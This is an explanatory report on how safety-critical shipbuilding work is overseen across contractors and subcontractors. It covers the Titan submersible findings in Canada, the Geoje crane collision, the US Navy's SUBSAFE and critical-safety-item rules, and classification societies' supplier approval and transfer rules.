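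In July 2021 an observer from the fisheries department went on an expedition and reported that Titan had no certification, that its builders had used an unusual material and that OceanGate had no insurance. Transport Canada didn't receive this information. When other departments asked about the expeditions, Transport Canada looked at the support ship, found that the ship was Canadian and certified, and concluded that oversight was adequate. The ship's certificates were genuine but didn't cover Titan, much as an approved fabricator's certificates wouldn't cover a weld it had sent to an unapproved workshop.

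Horizon Maritime Services, which managed the Polar Prince, never reviewed OceanGate's procedures in depth. The two companies agreed to treat their operations as separate, although Titan depended on the ship for towing, tracking and communication. After the surface team lost contact with Titan, the ship's master followed OceanGate's protocol, and more than eight hours passed before anyone alerted rescue authorities. An earlier call would not have saved the people in Titan, but in another accident it could save people trapped in a submersible that is still intact.

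### Canada's recommendations after Titan

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada made six recommendations, all addressed to the government department responsible for transport.

| Number | What the department should do | Bearing on Titan |
|---|---|---|
| M26-02 | Set criteria for risk-based oversight of Canadian commercial vessels that need no certificate | Little direct effect, because Titan was not Canadian, but such vessels make up about 75 percent of Canada's fleet |
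| M26-03 | Do the same for commercial vessels that are unregistered or that port inspections miss | Titan was both |
| M26-04 | Set up ways to obtain information from other departments | The fisheries observer's warnings could have reached marine safety staff |
| M26-05 | Press the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to make its 2001 guidelines for passenger submersibles part of binding rules | The guidelines have legal force only where a country adopts them |
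| M26-06 | Require every submersible that carries people to follow the guidelines if it is registered in Canada, uses a Canadian support ship or operates in Canadian waters or Canada's exclusive economic zone | Titan dived from a Canadian ship |
| M26-07 | Ensure that groups working on one vessel coordinate their safety management, including through a written document | OceanGate and Horizon had no such document |

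Recommendation M26-06 would close the most gaps. Titan dived to the wreck in international waters, beyond Canada's economic zone, but the rule would have covered those dives because the support ship was Canadian. The recommendation applies to any submersible with people inside, so an operator could not avoid it by calling its passengers specialists. The IMO guidelines recommend that a submersible meet the requirements of a classification society or the standards of the country where it is registered.

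An earlier Canadian policy shows why the wording matters. From 2005, Transport Canada had a policy of applying the IMO guidelines to passenger submersibles, but only on domestic voyages, and few of its staff knew about it. In 2024 the investigators told the department about seven other submersibles that had operated in Canada. The department replied that six were registered in Canada, mainly as workboats not intended for passengers, and so fell outside the policy.

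In April 2026, Transport Canada issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles that sets out existing requirements and adds a duty to report dives. The investigators welcomed it but noted that neither bulletins nor policies are enforceable. M26-06 would need binding rules, and even then an operator could hire a foreign support ship and sail from another country. That is a reason to pursue M26-05 as well, though an international agreement would probably take longer.

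### The 2017 crane collision at Geoje

The Geoje case concerns workers' safety and divided responsibility, not ship certification. On 1 May 2017, two cranes collided at Samsung Heavy Industries' shipyard in Geoje, South Korea, where workers were building an oil and gas platform for the French company Total. Six people died and 25 were injured, according to the OECD, an international economic organisation that later recorded a complaint about the accident.

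A 2019 Reuters investigation, carried by Insurance Journal, found that all the dead and injured worked for subcontractors. Nearly 1,500 subcontracted workers were at the Samsung yard that day, about 90 percent of the workforce. If six workers had been killed at random, there would have been about a 53 percent chance (0.9^6) that all six were subcontracted. The deaths alone are therefore weak evidence that subcontracted workers faced greater danger than Samsung's own staff.

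In 2018, a government-sanctioned panel of experts that investigated the accident reported that subcontractors' share of the workforce at Korean shipbuilders had risen from less than half in 2000 to more than 70 percent in 2014 and 2015. Subcontractors had passed work on to a third tier to cut costs further, which the panel said would "inevitably increase the risks of industrial accidents". That judgment concerns the industry as a whole and does not establish that an extra tier caused the cranes to collide.

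Samsung's control of the yard helps explain the panel's concern. Samsung ran the site where the cranes moved, although a subcontractor employed the workers. South Korea's labour ministry told Reuters that prime contractors best know the hazards at workplaces they control or manage. A third-tier employer would have known less about those hazards and had little power over a crane, even if it was responsible for its own workers' safety.

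Accident insurance premiums were based on the employer's record instead of the site's. Two lawmakers from the ruling party, citing internal government data, said that Samsung Group had received discounts of nearly 400 billion won (about $334 million) on its accident premiums between 2016 and June 2019. Its own staff had few accidents, and it was not liable for accidents to subcontractors' workers. An auditor who judged the yard by Samsung's insurance record would therefore have overlooked the subcontractors' workers, who suffered every death and injury in the collision.

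The courts also struggled to assign responsibility. In May 2019 a district court gave seven Samsung employees suspended jail sentences, partly because Samsung had reached settlements with victims' families, and prosecutors appealed. Haedong, a subcontractor that employed a surviving worker whose brother died in the collision, was not prosecuted and continued to work for Samsung.

A separate government-commissioned 2018 report examined 1,714 Korean rulings on industrial accidents between 2013 and 2017. More than 90 percent of offenders received suspended sentences or minor fines, and most of the fines were below 10 million won (about $8,500). Its lead author, law professor Kim Sung-ryong, warned that employers might find fines and compensation cheaper than safety equipment.

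Two Korean organisations also complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation lasted from November 2019 to June 2022 and failed. In October 2022 the Korean office that handles such complaints recommended that the company compensate or otherwise help victims it had left out, plan how to find others, and take the OECD's guidance into account when it checks for risks. The office asked for a progress report within six months. The published summary of its recommendations includes no limit on the number of subcontracting tiers.

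South Korea had already amended its safety law in January 2019, after a temporary worker's death at a power plant caused a public outcry. The amendments restricted subcontracting in a few areas from 2020. Lawyers and labour activists who studied the changes told Reuters that the restrictions would barely affect shipbuilding, which had nearly 2,000 accidents and 26 deaths in 2018. The labour ministry would not say whether the new law applied to shipyards.

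The ministry said it had widened the range of work sites where prime contractors are responsible for workers' safety. If the change covers shipyards, it could help more than a restriction on subcontracting, because a prime contractor would have to protect even a welder employed by a third-tier subcontractor while he was on its site. It would not protect the same welder in a subcontractor's own workshop.

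## Who may do safety-critical work on a US warship?

The US Navy restricts safety-critical work in several overlapping ways. Its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, licenses the organisations that do certain work on submarines. A separate purchasing rule limits who may supply critical parts for any Navy ship. Officials also review shipbuilders' subcontracts, and Navy offices called Supervisors of Shipbuilding watch construction at the major private yards. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, is responsible for most of these arrangements.

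### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) is the Navy's account to Congress. Sullivan, then the NAVSEA officer in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, testified that the exact cause was unknown, but that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface, probably because ice had blocked the air pipes.

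Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Twenty of those tested, about 14 percent, were substandard. If the other joints were similar, more than 400 in total were substandard. The yard had this evidence of a widespread fault before Thresher sailed.

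According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Thresher's last repairs took place at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which belonged to the Navy, so the disaster did not result from contracting work out. A volunteer research team has since studied more than 4,000 pages of records that the Navy began to release in 2020 after a lawsuit. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the team argues that the Navy underestimated the danger of nearly doubling its submarines' maximum depth, from 700 feet to a reported 1,300. This fits Sullivan's account, because a joint that holds at 700 feet may fail at 1,300.

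### What SUBSAFE covers and what proof it demands

The Navy created SUBSAFE two months after the loss. The programme is meant only to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure it can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For SUBSAFE, the Navy draws a "certification boundary" around the structures, systems and components that matter for watertightness and recovery. The invented shipyard's hull fitting would be inside this boundary, because seawater would come in if it broke.

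According to Sullivan, NAVSEA must evaluate, qualify and authorise every organisation that does SUBSAFE work. This rule applies to the Navy's own yards as well as to private firms. NASA (2002), which studied the programme for lessons about human space flight, reports that NAVSEA keeps a list of authorised organisations, including design yards, shipbuilders, naval shipyards and the Navy offices that supervise private yards. Each organisation has a SUBSAFE director who checks its compliance.

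It is less clear whether a foundry needs this authorisation. NASA doesn't include foundries in the groups it names, and its study covers purchased materials separately, under "material control". Material control begins with purchase contracts that state the right requirements, and continues through inspection on arrival, marking, storage and installation. The organisation that installs the material is ultimately responsible for it. If the Navy treats castings this way, the yard needs authorisation to weld the fitting into the hull, but the foundry needs only a contract that states the right requirements.

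SUBSAFE also requires documentary proof, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. NASA defines this as any statement of fact about quality based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. For the fitting, it could include test results for the steel, a record of each weld and the result of a pressure test. Workers sign to certify that they followed the requirements. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify even excellent work without this evidence.

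The Navy keeps the evidence for the submarine's whole life. Anyone who later opens up work inside the boundary must get authorisation, record what they do and show that they have restored the submarine to its certified condition. NAVSEA can also forbid a submarine to submerge if its crew or shipyard misses required inspections. A missing record can therefore keep a submarine in port, but Bradken's 32 years of falsified steel tests suggest that a forged one may go unnoticed.

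### Audits and separate lines of authority

Contractors check their own SUBSAFE work, the local Navy office checks the contractors, and NAVSEA's headquarters audits both. Headquarters uses two types of audit. A certification audit covers one submarine at the end of construction or a major overhaul. Auditors read a planned sample of its records and inspect a sample of its installed equipment. A functional audit covers an organisation, including its procedures and some of its work in progress.

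The two audits compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a submarine has 200 castings, five of which lack proper test records, and a certification audit examines 20 castings at random. It has about a 59 percent chance of missing all five. A functional audit of the yard might find the careless filing that caused the gaps, even without examining those five castings.

The Navy also divides authority over each submarine among three groups:

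- The programme manager controls cost, schedule and performance.
- The technical authority sets the technical requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions.
- The submarine safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits compliance.

Before sea trials, the technical authority and the safety office must both approve the submarine's documents. The programme manager then presents them to a certifying official, who must consider any dissent. A second review follows the trials. NASA summed up the programme's resistance to budget pressure as "no certification, no submarine". A manager whose submarine is late therefore cannot decide alone to accept a weak fitting to save time.

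Programme managers for new submarines also have a separate reporting line from the safety office. They answer through a submarine acquisition executive to an assistant secretary of the Navy, while the safety office answers through NAVSEA's commander to the Chief of Naval Operations. The separation is weaker for submarines in service, whose programme managers belong to the same directorate as the safety office. NAVSEA has also let some yards and supervising offices decide whether to allow limited departures from the requirements, partly because it had to cut its own staff.

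Private yards have a similar division. Under NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019), the Navy's chief engineer at a yard answers to both the local Supervisor of Shipbuilding and NAVSEA's chief engineer. This engineer decides whether work meets the specification and how serious any departure is. NAVSEA's audits of private yards are independent in the strict sense, but its audits of naval shipyards are less clearly so, because NAVSEA also manages those yards.

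SUBSAFE's record is impressive. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, when Sullivan testified. It lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but submarine design and training also changed over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not explain all of it.

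The separate safety office cannot explain the whole record either, because the Navy set it up only in 1985, after the programme had weakened. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency after years of success, and people had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

### Who may supply a critical part

SUBSAFE covers only submarines. In section 130 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2007, Congress required a quality control policy for critical parts of ships in general, as it already had for aircraft. The Department of Defense put the policy into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the government-wide purchasing rules. The department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Ship Critical Safety Items* (2008) covers any part, assembly or support equipment with a characteristic whose failure,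 malfunction or absence could cause the loss of the ship, serious damage to it, or an unacceptable risk of injury or death.

The rule works in four steps:

1. The design control activity, which is the Navy command responsible for the ship's seaworthiness, decides which items are critical.
2. It approves the qualification requirements and then decides which suppliers and products meet them.
3. If an unapproved supplier makes an offer, the contracting officer refers it to the design control activity. Under DFARS's *209.270-4 Procedures*, the supplier or its product must pass before the date set for awarding the contract.
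4. Under DFARS's *209.270-3 Policy*, the Navy may buy the item only from an approved source. The same applies to contracts for modifying, repairing or overhauling it.

These steps give officials who want a low price or quick delivery less control over the choice of suppliers. A contracting officer can choose among approved foundries but cannot add a cheaper one to the list.

Inspectors also need to know which items are critical. Since 2011, contracting officers have had to insert a clause that lists any critical safety items in the contract and subjects them to "heightened, risk-based surveillance" by the government's quality representative. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Identification of Critical Safety Items* (2011) describes the clause as a way to alert government inspectors to checks that were already mandatory. One commenter asked about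 body armour and helmets, whose failure can also kill. The department replied that no equivalent statute covered them and passed the comment to its contract inspection agency.

The rules also restrict what inspectors may accept. If a critical item does not meet its specification, only the head of the design control activity may approve its use, though the activity can delegate decisions about minor faults. That official must also agree before anyone authorises a certificate of conformance for the item.

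This last restriction is easy to misread. Manufacturers often send certificates with their goods stating that the goods meet the specification. But the federal clause on certificates of conformance allows a government quality specialist, in certain circumstances, to let a contractor ship goods without inspection. A commenter on the 2008 rule reported that some officials had confused the two and refused to accept parts at inspection because a manufacturer's certificate came with them. The Department of Defense declined to clarify the wording in its final version, saying that officials should read it alongside the federal rule. So the foundry may still certify its casting, but the certificate cannot replace a government inspection unless the design control activity agrees.

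The approved-source rule governs only contracts the Navy itself signs. If the Navy buys a spare hull fitting directly, the seller needs approval. If the Navy buys a complete submarine, its contract is with the yard, and the DFARS text does not expressly require the yard to buy its fittings from approved sources. The 2011 clause on critical safety items, as published, does not require contractors to repeat it in their subcontracts either. On the day the clause was published, the Department of Defense published a list of eight clauses that contractors had to repeat, where they applied, in subcontracts for commercial items at every tier. The list included a clause on reporting potential safety problems but not the one on critical safety items.

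The Navy may fill this gap in other ways. NAVSEA's guidance for engineers at private yards covers source approval for critical safety items, and NAVSEA also has two instructions on the subject. A shipbuilding contract can also require approved sources. The yard's obligation would then come from that contract, and each subcontractor would have to pass it on to its own suppliers.

### Consent to subcontracts

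The Navy can also require a yard to get permission before it hires a subcontractor. Before consenting, the official considers, among other things, why the yard chose the firm and whether the order accurately states the Navy's technical requirements. According to NAVSEA, its staff may fully review the technical content of important subcontracts and spot-check others. They compare the order with the drawings and quality requirements, and check that materials needing prior qualification come from suppliers on the approved list.

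Many orders don't need consent, however. NAVSEA reviews the purchasing systems of large contractors every three years, or more often if it finds serious problems. If it approves a yard's system, the yard no longer needs consent for subcontracts under fixed-price contracts, or for specified subcontracts under contracts that reimburse its costs. The Navy can still require consent for orders it lists in the contract, either individually or by class, such as all castings for the pressure hull. In urgent cases, an official can approve a subcontract after the yard has signed it.

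Consent and purchasing reviews have limited value as safety checks. A purchasing review assesses how efficiently a contractor spends public money and whether it follows government policy. A yard could pass by choosing its suppliers fairly and documenting its prices, even if one supplier made poor steel. Consent applies to subcontracts that the prime contractor signs, so the Navy might approve a yard's order with a fabricator without seeing the fabricator's order with a machine shop.

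NAVSEA's definition of a subcontract might not cover the stress calculation for the hull fitting, because the yard gets it from its foreign sister company without a purchase order. Such an order would seem to count as a subcontract. Without one, the calculation would have to qualify as a transfer between affiliates, which the definition mentions only for commercial items. A standard valve from the sister company would qualify, but a calculation made for one submarine is hardly a commercial item.

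Engineering rules are a better way to bring that calculation under audit. The Navy's engineers at a yard generally review every design document that needs government approval and audit those that don't. SUBSAFE certification covers both design and fabrication, and its functional audits include engineering offices. These checks depend on the work itself, so the Navy can demand the evidence behind the calculation whether or not the two companies signed a contract.

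### The Supervisors of Shipbuilding

The Supervisors' staff make tens of thousands of observations during the construction of each ship. But they traditionally do little or no on-site quality checking away from the yards, according to *Navy Shipbuilding* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They rely on the shipbuilder to control its suppliers and on the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which inspects suppliers when a Supervisor sends it a letter of delegation.

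DCMA received more than 600 of these letters a year in 2019 and 2020. The Supervisor at Groton, Connecticut, typically used over 200 for Virginia-class submarines, compared with roughly 15 to 20 for the two surface ships GAO gives as examples. This suggests that submarine suppliers get more attention, but GAO doesn't report how many suppliers each programme had, so its figures don't show what share of them an inspector visited.

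GAO links weak oversight of critical suppliers to the risk of serious defects, such as those in the missile tubes for the Columbia-class submarine. Repairing such defects takes a long time and can delay the whole programme. In January 2021 GAO recommended that the Navy consider whether more Columbia materials needed government inspection at the supplier's plant.

Equipment the Navy buys itself can also go without close inspection by its Supervisors. When the Navy delivers such equipment to a yard, the Supervisor starts checking it when it arrives, mainly for damage and missing parts. For the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, the Navy bought a new system for catching landing aircraft, and the system had a long history of problems. Other government inspectors examined it at the supplier's plant, but the Supervisor's staff did not see it before it reached the yard. The Navy then excluded it from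 inspection during the ship's acceptance trials.

Contracts also gave the Supervisors uneven powers. In 2010 the Navy wrote a standard set of quality requirements for shipbuilding contracts, but none of the 12 contracts GAO examined included it, though some were older than the standard and some had similar terms. Only two gave the government electronic access to the shipbuilder's quality data, and five did not require a quality plan with even partial government approval. GAO had raised the problem in 2013, and the Navy had taken no action.

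The Supervisors had less independence than SUBSAFE's safety office. They had little say before the Navy awarded contracts, and the Navy's process for accepting a finished ship did not include a report from them. Their project managers answered both to the Supervisor and to the programme manager whose ship they were checking. In 2022, the Navy agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, including using the quality standard regularly and requiring a Supervisor's report before acceptance. Congress had already ordered the Navy to appoint a deputy commander for the Supervisors.

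### Outsourced submarine work

In late 2020 the Navy set up a team to re-examine how it oversees the supply chain for nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers, including work that shipbuilders outsource. The team finished by November 2021 and concluded that the Supervisors needed dedicated quality staff to watch how shipbuilders manage their suppliers. But when GAO reported in April 2022, the Navy had not decided how many people it needed or how to pay for them.

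Whether those staff arrived matters a great deal for submarine work that yards outsourced in 2025 and 2026. The Supervisor's staff can walk over and watch a yard build its own hull sections, but when the yard outsources them, the Navy needs its own people at the other firm or a DCMA inspector with clear instructions. Some of the Navy's checks also weaken when a shipbuilder works as a subcontractor. According to GAO, the government generally doesn't directly monitor such a firm's business systems, such as purchasing. GAO called these cases uncommon, but they would become more common if yards outsourced whole sections to other shipbuilders.

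To judge the Navy's oversight of this work, Congress would need to know which outside plants do SUBSAFE work, how often government inspectors visit each one, and how many critical parts come from lower-tier firms that no inspector has visited. Counting letters of delegation would not provide this information, because one letter might lead to frequent visits and another to an occasional check of records.

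### The casting's route to the submarine

Together, these rules give the Navy several chances to find a bad hull fitting. But four contracts separate the Navy from the foundry, and a bad fitting can get past any of the checks.

| Stage | The Navy's check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sister company calculates the stress | Navy engineers review or audit the design | They may see the result but not who did the work |
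| The yard orders a hull section from the fabricator | Consent, if the contract requires it | Approval of the yard's purchasing system may remove the need for consent |
| The fabricator orders the fitting from the machine shop | Requirements that the yard passes down | The Navy may not see this order |
| The machine shop orders the casting from the foundry | A DCMA inspection, if a Supervisor asks for one | The Supervisor may not know that the foundry is involved |
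| The hull section reaches the yard | Inspection on arrival and a review of test records | A forged test result may look genuine |
| The yard finishes the submarine | A SUBSAFE certification audit | The fitting may not be in the sample |

The weakest point is the machine shop's order to the foundry. If the Navy designates the fitting as a critical safety item but approves only the machine shop as its source, the shop could change foundries and the approved list would stay the same. The Navy could prevent this by requiring approval of both firms and making the shop report any change of foundry. Outside tests of each batch would still help, because an approved foundry that can make good steel can also produce a bad batch.

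### Costs in competition and delay

Approved-source rules can raise prices by reducing the number of firms that can compete. Suppose each foundry's cost for a casting is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 140, and the foundry with the lowest cost wins at a price just below the next-lowest cost. With four approved foundries, the average price would be about 116. With two, it would be about 127, or 9 percent more. The real effect could be larger if the two foundries learned to avoid undercutting each other, or smaller if the excluded foundries would have been expensive.

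The rules can also cause delay. If the Navy must place an order within six months and a new foundry needs nine months of tests, the foundry can't win that order, however good its steel. A foundry can ask for qualification before the Navy needs the part, but it would then have to pay for trial castings with no guarantee of a sale. Small foundries may find that hard to justify for a part the Navy buys only occasionally.

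There is little official evidence on the size of these costs. In 2008 the Department of Defense expected no significant effect on small businesses, because the rule mainly concerned the department's internal duties and the Navy already had strict quality controls for these items. It did not estimate the effect on prices or delivery times. However, the Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing Bradken's castings after the fraud came to light, so the savings from cheaper but less reliable suppliers could disappear quickly.

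Having few suppliers can also make the rule harder to enforce. GAO's 2021 report on the Columbia class referred in its title to "an atrophied supplier base". If only one or two foundries can make a hull casting, the Navy may hesitate to remove one after a bad audit, because that could stop work on several submarines. Qualifying a second or third foundry would cost money up front, but it would make a threat to withdraw approval more believable.

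## How do classification societies control suppliers and subcontractors on merchant ships?

Classification societies do most of the technical checking on merchant ships, which have no single inspector like NAVSEA. Titan never had certification from any of these societies. A society checks a ship's design and construction against its own published rules, then surveys the ship throughout its working life. *Classification societies* (2022), a guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), counts more than 50 organisations that offer some form of classification. IACS members class over 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

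Classification societies have considerable power over suppliers, because a shipyard cannot deliver a classed ship without the society's certificate. Their power over shipowners is less secure, because an owner pays for the surveys of its ships and can move the ships to another society.

### The society's customers and the flag state

The shipyard usually hires and pays the society during construction, though the owner often names it in the building contract. Once the ship enters service, the owner pays. The society's surveys resemble third-party audits because it does none of the building or repair work, but its income comes from the firms it inspects.

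Each ship also has a flag state, the country that registers it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the flag state responsible for technical control of its ships. Many flag states lack the engineers or worldwide offices to inspect ships themselves, so international conventions let them delegate inspections to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society.

IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), which took effect in January 2015, requires the flag state to specify which tasks it delegates. These can include approving drawings and materials, carrying out surveys, and issuing or withdrawing certificates. A state might delegate all of these tasks or keep surveys of passenger ships for its own staff.

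A society can issue two kinds of certificate for the same ship. A class certificate confirms that the ship meets the society's rules. A statutory certificate, issued on the flag state's behalf, confirms that it meets international conventions and national law. One survey often covers both. According to IACS, if a ship loses its class, the flag state generally invalidates the statutory certificates for its construction and equipment. An owner who dismisses a society therefore needs to find another one quickly.

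### A steel plate and a weld

Suppose the invented shipyard also builds oil tankers. It orders one block, a large section of a tanker's hull, from an outside yard, which buys its steel plate from a mill.

The mill first needs the society's approval. *Maintaining Quality In The Supply Chain*, a Lloyd's Register paper on naval shipbuilding by James, Palmer and White, describes works approval as confirmation that a manufacturer has the facilities, qualified people and processes to make a material. This is a licensing rule, and the approval is limited in scope. In one case, a works had approval only for castings much smaller than the propulsion part it was due to make. The society agreed to extend the approval if the first large castings passed destructive tests. After many castings and six months of delay, it was clear that the works could not make the part, and the project looked for another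 supplier.

The approved mill must still test samples of its steel. The society can issue a "3.2" material certificate for the mill's plate, named after a category in a European standard, which requires an outside inspector as well as the manufacturer's own. A 3.1 certificate requires only the manufacturer's inspector. Bradken's laboratory director invented passing results, which is harder to do when a surveyor watches the test. A surveyor who only countersigns the mill's figures adds very little assurance.

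The yard must also be able to match each plate to its certificate. James and colleagues describe a manufacturer that supplied several compressors for a naval ship but could not produce verified, traceable records for the high-pressure parts. The project had to order new compressors, although nobody had shown that the originals were defective.

Classification rules contain at least nine levels of product verification, and the checks become stricter as the risk rises. Under one Lloyd's Register scheme, makers of some engine components can test their products without a surveyor present. Societies accept a manufacturer's own certificate of conformance in only a few cases, such as electric motors under 100 kilowatts. A certificate for the manufacturer's quality management system is not enough to confirm a product's design or test results. Manufacturers with good quality systems have sometimes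 repeated the same mistake in every part they made.

The society approves the welding procedure and the welder separately. To qualify the procedure, the block yard joins sample plates using the steel, filler wire, electric current and welding position it plans to use on the tanker. A laboratory then cuts up the joint and tests its strength, flexibility and toughness. A welder qualifies by making a test piece in the positions the job requires, because someone who welds well on a flat surface may do poor work overhead.

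These tests show that the method works and that the welder can follow it. A weld made months later, perhaps in the rain at the end of a shift, may still be unsound, so the yard examines finished welds by eye and checks some with X-rays or ultrasound. IACS also has requirements for any outside firm the yard hires to do this. A revised version of them takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IACS's *UR W35 Rev2 CLN* (2025).

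### Survey at the block yard

The block is part of the hull, so the society's rules apply to it wherever the welding takes place. The society's contract may be only with the main yard, which would give it no right to enter the block yard. But it can refuse to issue the tanker's class certificate if its surveyors cannot inspect the block. This gives the main yard a strong reason to require access for the surveyors in its contract with the block yard, and the block yard a strong reason to require it from the steel mill.

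This works like a routing rule, because the block has to pass the society's survey before it can become part of a classed ship. It deals with the first-tier problem better than a flow-down clause alone, because if the block yard's contract doesn't provide for access, the surveyor will find out on arrival, before the society has certified anything.

A surveyor has to inspect a hull block while it is being built. A surveyor who first sees it at the main yard can measure it and retest some welds, but cannot watch workers align the plates or check a joint that later steelwork has covered. The society therefore needs to know early which yard is building the block and have a surveyor nearby.

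IMO's code also requires societies to check their own surveyors. Each year a society must carry out a "vertical contract audit" of its construction surveys. This audit follows a single job and includes watching the work in progress. The society must also audit each of its survey offices at least once every three years and visit some of the shipyards and firms those offices cover.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), a society that finds that a component does not match its certificate may refuse to let the yard install it, and must immediately tell the other societies that the EU recognises. Without this warning, the manufacturer might sell the rejected part to a yard that uses a different society.

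### Outside firms whose measurements surveyors use

Once the tanker enters service, surveyors inspect it every year, most thoroughly at the end of each five-year cycle. They examine a sample of the ship and rely on the owner to report damage between visits. As the hull corrodes, they also need to know how much steel is left. The owner usually hires an outside firm to measure this with ultrasound.

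A small measurement error can determine whether an owner has to pay for new steel. Suppose the rules allow a 16-millimetre plate to lose 20 percent of its thickness, and the owner must replace it once it wears down to 12.8 millimetres. If the plate is really 12.5 millimetres thick and the firm records 13.0, the owner avoids that cost. The firm might record the wrong figure through carelessness or to please its customer, and the surveyor could not tell which from the figure alone.

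IACS Unified Requirement Z17 requires outside firms to be approved if surveyors use their results. IACS's *Procedural Requirements for Service Suppliers* (2023) is the eighteenth revision of Z17. The July 2026 rules of the French society Bureau Veritas follow the twenty-first revision, according to its *NR533 Approval of Service Suppliers* (2026).

A firm that wants approval must describe its experience, equipment, training and procedures. Under Bureau Veritas' *Approval of Service Suppliers* (2026), it must also disclose other activities that might create a conflict of interest, and list its agents, subsidiaries and subcontractors. Its technicians need at least a year of supervised on-the-job training, and its supervisors need two years' experience in the work.

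Under the rules, a firm can ask to include its subsidiaries, but not its subcontractors, in its own approval. The parent and subsidiaries must all have certified quality systems, and the parent must have effective control over the subsidiaries' systems. A measuring firm that subcontracts part of a job must tell the society, and the subcontractor must meet the same approval requirements. An approved firm therefore can't sign off on the work of an unapproved one, as some US airlines' mechanics did for uncertified repair shops.

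When a society accepts work from a firm it has approved, it answers to the flag state for that work as if it were its own, so it cannot simply blame the measuring firm. Losing approval is also a serious threat to the firm. IACS (2023) lists a procedure for reporting the cancellation of a thickness-measurement firm's approval, and such reports make it harder for a firm that one society has dropped to keep working under another.

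The requirement to use an approved firm doesn't cover thickness measurements on fishing vessels or some small ships. Unless the flag state decides otherwise, Bureau Veritas also doesn't require firms that examine the bow, stern and side doors of vehicle ferries to be approved. A surveyor can still examine the doors, but the rules provide less assurance about any outside firm that helps.

Approval also doesn't solve the payment problem, because the owner still chooses and pays the measuring firm. The surveyor can reduce the problem by choosing where to measure, watching the work and repeating a few readings. In the invented case, a second reading of 12.5 millimetres would show that the plate needed replacing and give the surveyor a reason to doubt the firm's other figures.

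### Rules on the society's own independence

IMO's code applies to every recognised organisation. The EU regulation applies to societies that work for EU member states, and its original 2009 version is stricter than the code on several points.

| Subject | IMO's code | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to owners and builders | The society and its responsible staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain what they certify | Shipowners, shipbuilders and others in the business of making, repairing or operating ships may not control the society |
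| Links to a customer | The society and its staff may not engage in activities that could compromise their judgement | The society may not work for a shipowner or operator with which it has business, personal or family links, and the ban extends to its surveyors |
| Income | The society may not depend substantially on one commercial firm | The same |
| Surveyors | They must be the society's own employees, except for radio surveys | They must work exclusively for the society or, in exceptional cases, for another recognised society |
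| Companies in the group | The society must document its relationship to its parent or associated companies | Recognition goes to the parent and covers every company that helps provide its services worldwide |

The ban on business links cannot include the survey contract, because then no society could accept a paying customer. It presumably refers to other ties, such as a shared investment. The ban names owners and operators but not shipbuilders, even though the shipyard is usually the society's customer during construction. A builder is not allowed to control the society, but a lesser commercial tie would be prohibited only if IMO's more general wording covered it.

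The limit on dependence on any single customer does little to reduce a society's dependence on shipowners as a group. A society with 1,000 customers that each provide 0.1 percent of its income would easily meet the limit. No single owner could threaten its survival, but it could still lose business from many owners if it gained a reputation for strictness.

Both sets of rules restrict subcontracting by classification societies. A society can't give a hull survey to a freelance inspector. IMO makes an exception for radio surveys, where a society can use non-exclusive surveyors but remains responsible for the certification. The society must keep full control of any service it outsources, and the flag state can demand additional checks.

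The EU also anticipated that a society might divide itself into several companies, so it defines an organisation as a legal entity together with its subsidiaries and anything else under its control. That control can come from contracts or from influence in practice. A society could not escape the rules by moving its surveyors into a subsidiary in another country.

A classification society must state in its contracts that it will issue a certificate only if the shipowner does not oppose visits by European Commission inspectors. This requirement is similar to a flow-down clause. The society also may not use a contract clause to withhold information from the Commission.

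### Carrying repair orders to a new society

Suppose a surveyor tells the tanker's owner to replace a corroded frame within three months, a requirement that societies call a condition of class. The owner might prefer to move the tanker to another society, whose surveyor will examine only a sample of the hull and may miss the frame. The EU says its transfer rules are meant partly to prevent this kind of move.

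When a ship changes society, the old society must give the new one access to the ship's history, including overdue surveys, overdue conditions and any restrictions on how the ship operates. The new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed the overdue surveys and repairs. The repairs must follow the old society's instructions, so the owner can't negotiate a cheaper repair with the new surveyor.

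IMO's rule covers only "overdue" repairs, so if the owner still has two months to replace the frame, the rule does not require the repair before the transfer. Under a separate agreement between IACS members, the condition still applies after the transfer, with its original deadline. The EU's wording, "overdue recommendations or conditions of class", is ambiguous and might also cover conditions whose deadlines have not passed.

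The two sets of rules also differ on when the new society must tell the old one how the owner dealt with each overdue item. IMO gives the new society a month after it issues its certificates. The EU rule requires it to do so before issuing them, which gives the old society a chance to object while the owner still needs the certificates.

Classification societies must agree on special precautions for transfers of ships aged 15 or more, and for ships arriving from a society without recognition. If a ship has lost its class or is changing society for safety reasons, the flag state must have a chance to say whether the ship needs a full inspection. EU-recognised societies must also report transfers within 72 hours to the database that port inspectors use.

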